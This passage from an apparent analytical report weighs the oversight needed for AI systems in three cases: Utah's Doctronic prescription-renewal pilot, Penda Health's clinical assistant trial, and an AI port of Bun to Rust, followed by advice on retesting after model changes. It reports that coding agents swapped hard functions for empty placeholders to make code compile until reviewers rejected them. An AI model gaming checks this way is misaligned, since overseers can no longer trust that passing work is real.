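- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's agreement with the state requires it to log every decision point and report monthly, including how often physicians agreed with the system. The agreement sets no pass marks for these measures. It also requires Doctronic to indemnify the state and preserves patients' right to sue, but it doesn't require the company to carry insurance.

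Even with no errors, 250 patients would only support a claim that fewer than 1.2% of patients get a wrong decision. With 1,250 patients, that limit would fall to 0.24%. The system covers 191 drugs, so the first phase could include little more than one patient per drug, and reviewers could easily miss a fault that affected only one blood thinner. Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Doctronic may have adopted this rule voluntarily, but the agreement doesn't require it.

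Doctronic's proposal cites an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which the company's founders co-authored. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study gives only weak support to a claim about renewals, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should keep taking a drug.

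Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure favours the system, because the second physician reviewed none of the cases that the first had approved and so could only raise the approval rate. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

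These numbers are small and come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who tried to manipulate it.

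The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, which the pilot was still in after seven months, but it won't apply to the later phases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires review of all of them. The state should settle which rule applies before that phase begins.

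### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a model to check its clinicians' work but leaves every decision to them. The tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

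Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

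Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but wasn't statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI Consult improves clinicians' recorded work, but not yet that it makes patients healthier.

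The trial also recorded what clinicians did with the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem was probably that clinicians followed it too little. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it limits how much good an accurate model can do.

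Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but warned that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

### Porting Bun to Rust in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Rewrites like this usually take longer than planned, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

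In May 2026, an early version of Claude Fable 5 ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account.

Sumner began with three of the 1,448 files. During the full port, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. At least two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. When the agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile, Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

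The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which made over a million individual checks. The suite was in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, so it could test the new version without being translated. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He read a lot of the code, but nobody read all million new lines.

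After the merge, Sumner offered the new version as a preview rather than a full release, and Anthropic's Claude Code began using it in June. By his July report, people had found 19 faults introduced by the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust dropped a line from the release build that it had kept in the build developers used for testing. In another, a leftover placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

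The team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with unusual inputs. After 100 billion runs, the parser tests had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs, so the 19 new ones seem acceptable, though there may be others that nobody has found.

### How verifiability shaped the review

Bun could rely on little human reading of the code because a program could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Developers could also go back to the old version if the new one failed, whereas a patient can't undo taking a drug. In Utah, a physician can check every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, at least at first, but has to rely on the patient's answers. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether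 to require access to patients' existing health records.

At Penda, nobody can tell during a consultation whether a treatment will work. The trial needed two weeks of follow-up and an expert panel to judge the outcome, so it made sense to leave each decision with the clinician. The contract review falls between these cases, because nobody has a test suite for clauses that the agent missed. The closest substitute is a collection of past deals that lawyers read in full.

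### What experienced users do

People who use agents every day often give them more authority without any formal case. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

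The longest runs also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain it and that existing models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company calls this a "deployment overhang" and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

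Anthropic may well be right about many programming tasks. If so, users who approve every harmless file edit are wasting their time. But familiarity with an agent isn't evidence that it is reliable, because someone who has run 750 sessions knows its habits but only the mistakes they noticed. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it, and those who remain would then be more trusting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. A 50% success rate is also a poor argument for leaving an agent unsupervised on a high-stakes task.

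Most of this use is software work, where a programmer can run tests and undo a bad change. But a lawyer could complete 750 contract reviews without noticing the clauses that the agent missed. OpenAI made a similar argument about medicine when it described the Penda study, citing a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. The later trial suggests that closing such a gap doesn't guarantee better results for patients.

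A firm can use Anthropic's finding without accepting its conclusion. The firm could compare errors in work that lawyers approved step by step with those in work the model did unattended, then remove the approvals that don't catch any.

### When an approval lapses

An approval applies only to the system the organisation tested, and the most capable models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The law firm needed five live deals to reach sampled review, so at one deal a month, a newer model might come out before it finished. The firm may prefer to keep using the older version, but developers eventually retire their models, so it should ask how much notice the developer will give.

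Research findings can also lag behind the models. The Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results on 26 June 2026 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu and colleagues say their results should serve as a benchmark for that time, not as a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

A change can also come from the organisation itself. After some of its system's referrals were found to be overly cautious, Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use. An agent that learns from its work can also change without anyone updating it. Pan and colleagues recommend treating such a system as a new version each time it retains a change, and testing it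 again.

To know what has changed, the firm needs a log of:

- the model version, effort setting, instructions, tools and permissions;
- every file the agent opened, and every file it couldn't read;
- each answer, with the passages behind it and any stated confidence;
- who reviewed the answer, how long they took and what they changed;
- errors that came to light later, and how many contracts the agent had processed by then.

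The firm needs the last figure to turn its errors into a rate.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or effort setting | All the past deals, then one deal with full review |
| New instructions | Past deals that nobody used to write them, then one deal with full review |
| New tool, or an update to the harness | The checks on opening and quoting files, then one past deal |
| New kind of contract | Every stage, for that kind only |
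| A missed clause that nobody can explain | Full review until somebody finds the cause |
| No known change | Twenty contracts with known answers, before each deal |

The first retest takes less work than the original approval because the firm now has nine deals, with 361 known clauses, that it didn't use when writing the instructions. A new version that misses no more than five of those clauses stays within the 3% limit. Lawyers need to read only the contracts where the new version disagrees with the established answers. The firm should also check whether the new version misses clauses that the old one found, because two versions with the same miss rate can have different weaknesses.

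New kinds of input are easy to overlook because nobody at the firm has changed anything. If the next manufacturer buys its parts in Germany, the agent may receive 80 contracts in German and fill in all 80 rows as confidently as before. A simple program could check each file's language, length and scan quality before the agent starts, and send anything outside the tested range to a lawyer.
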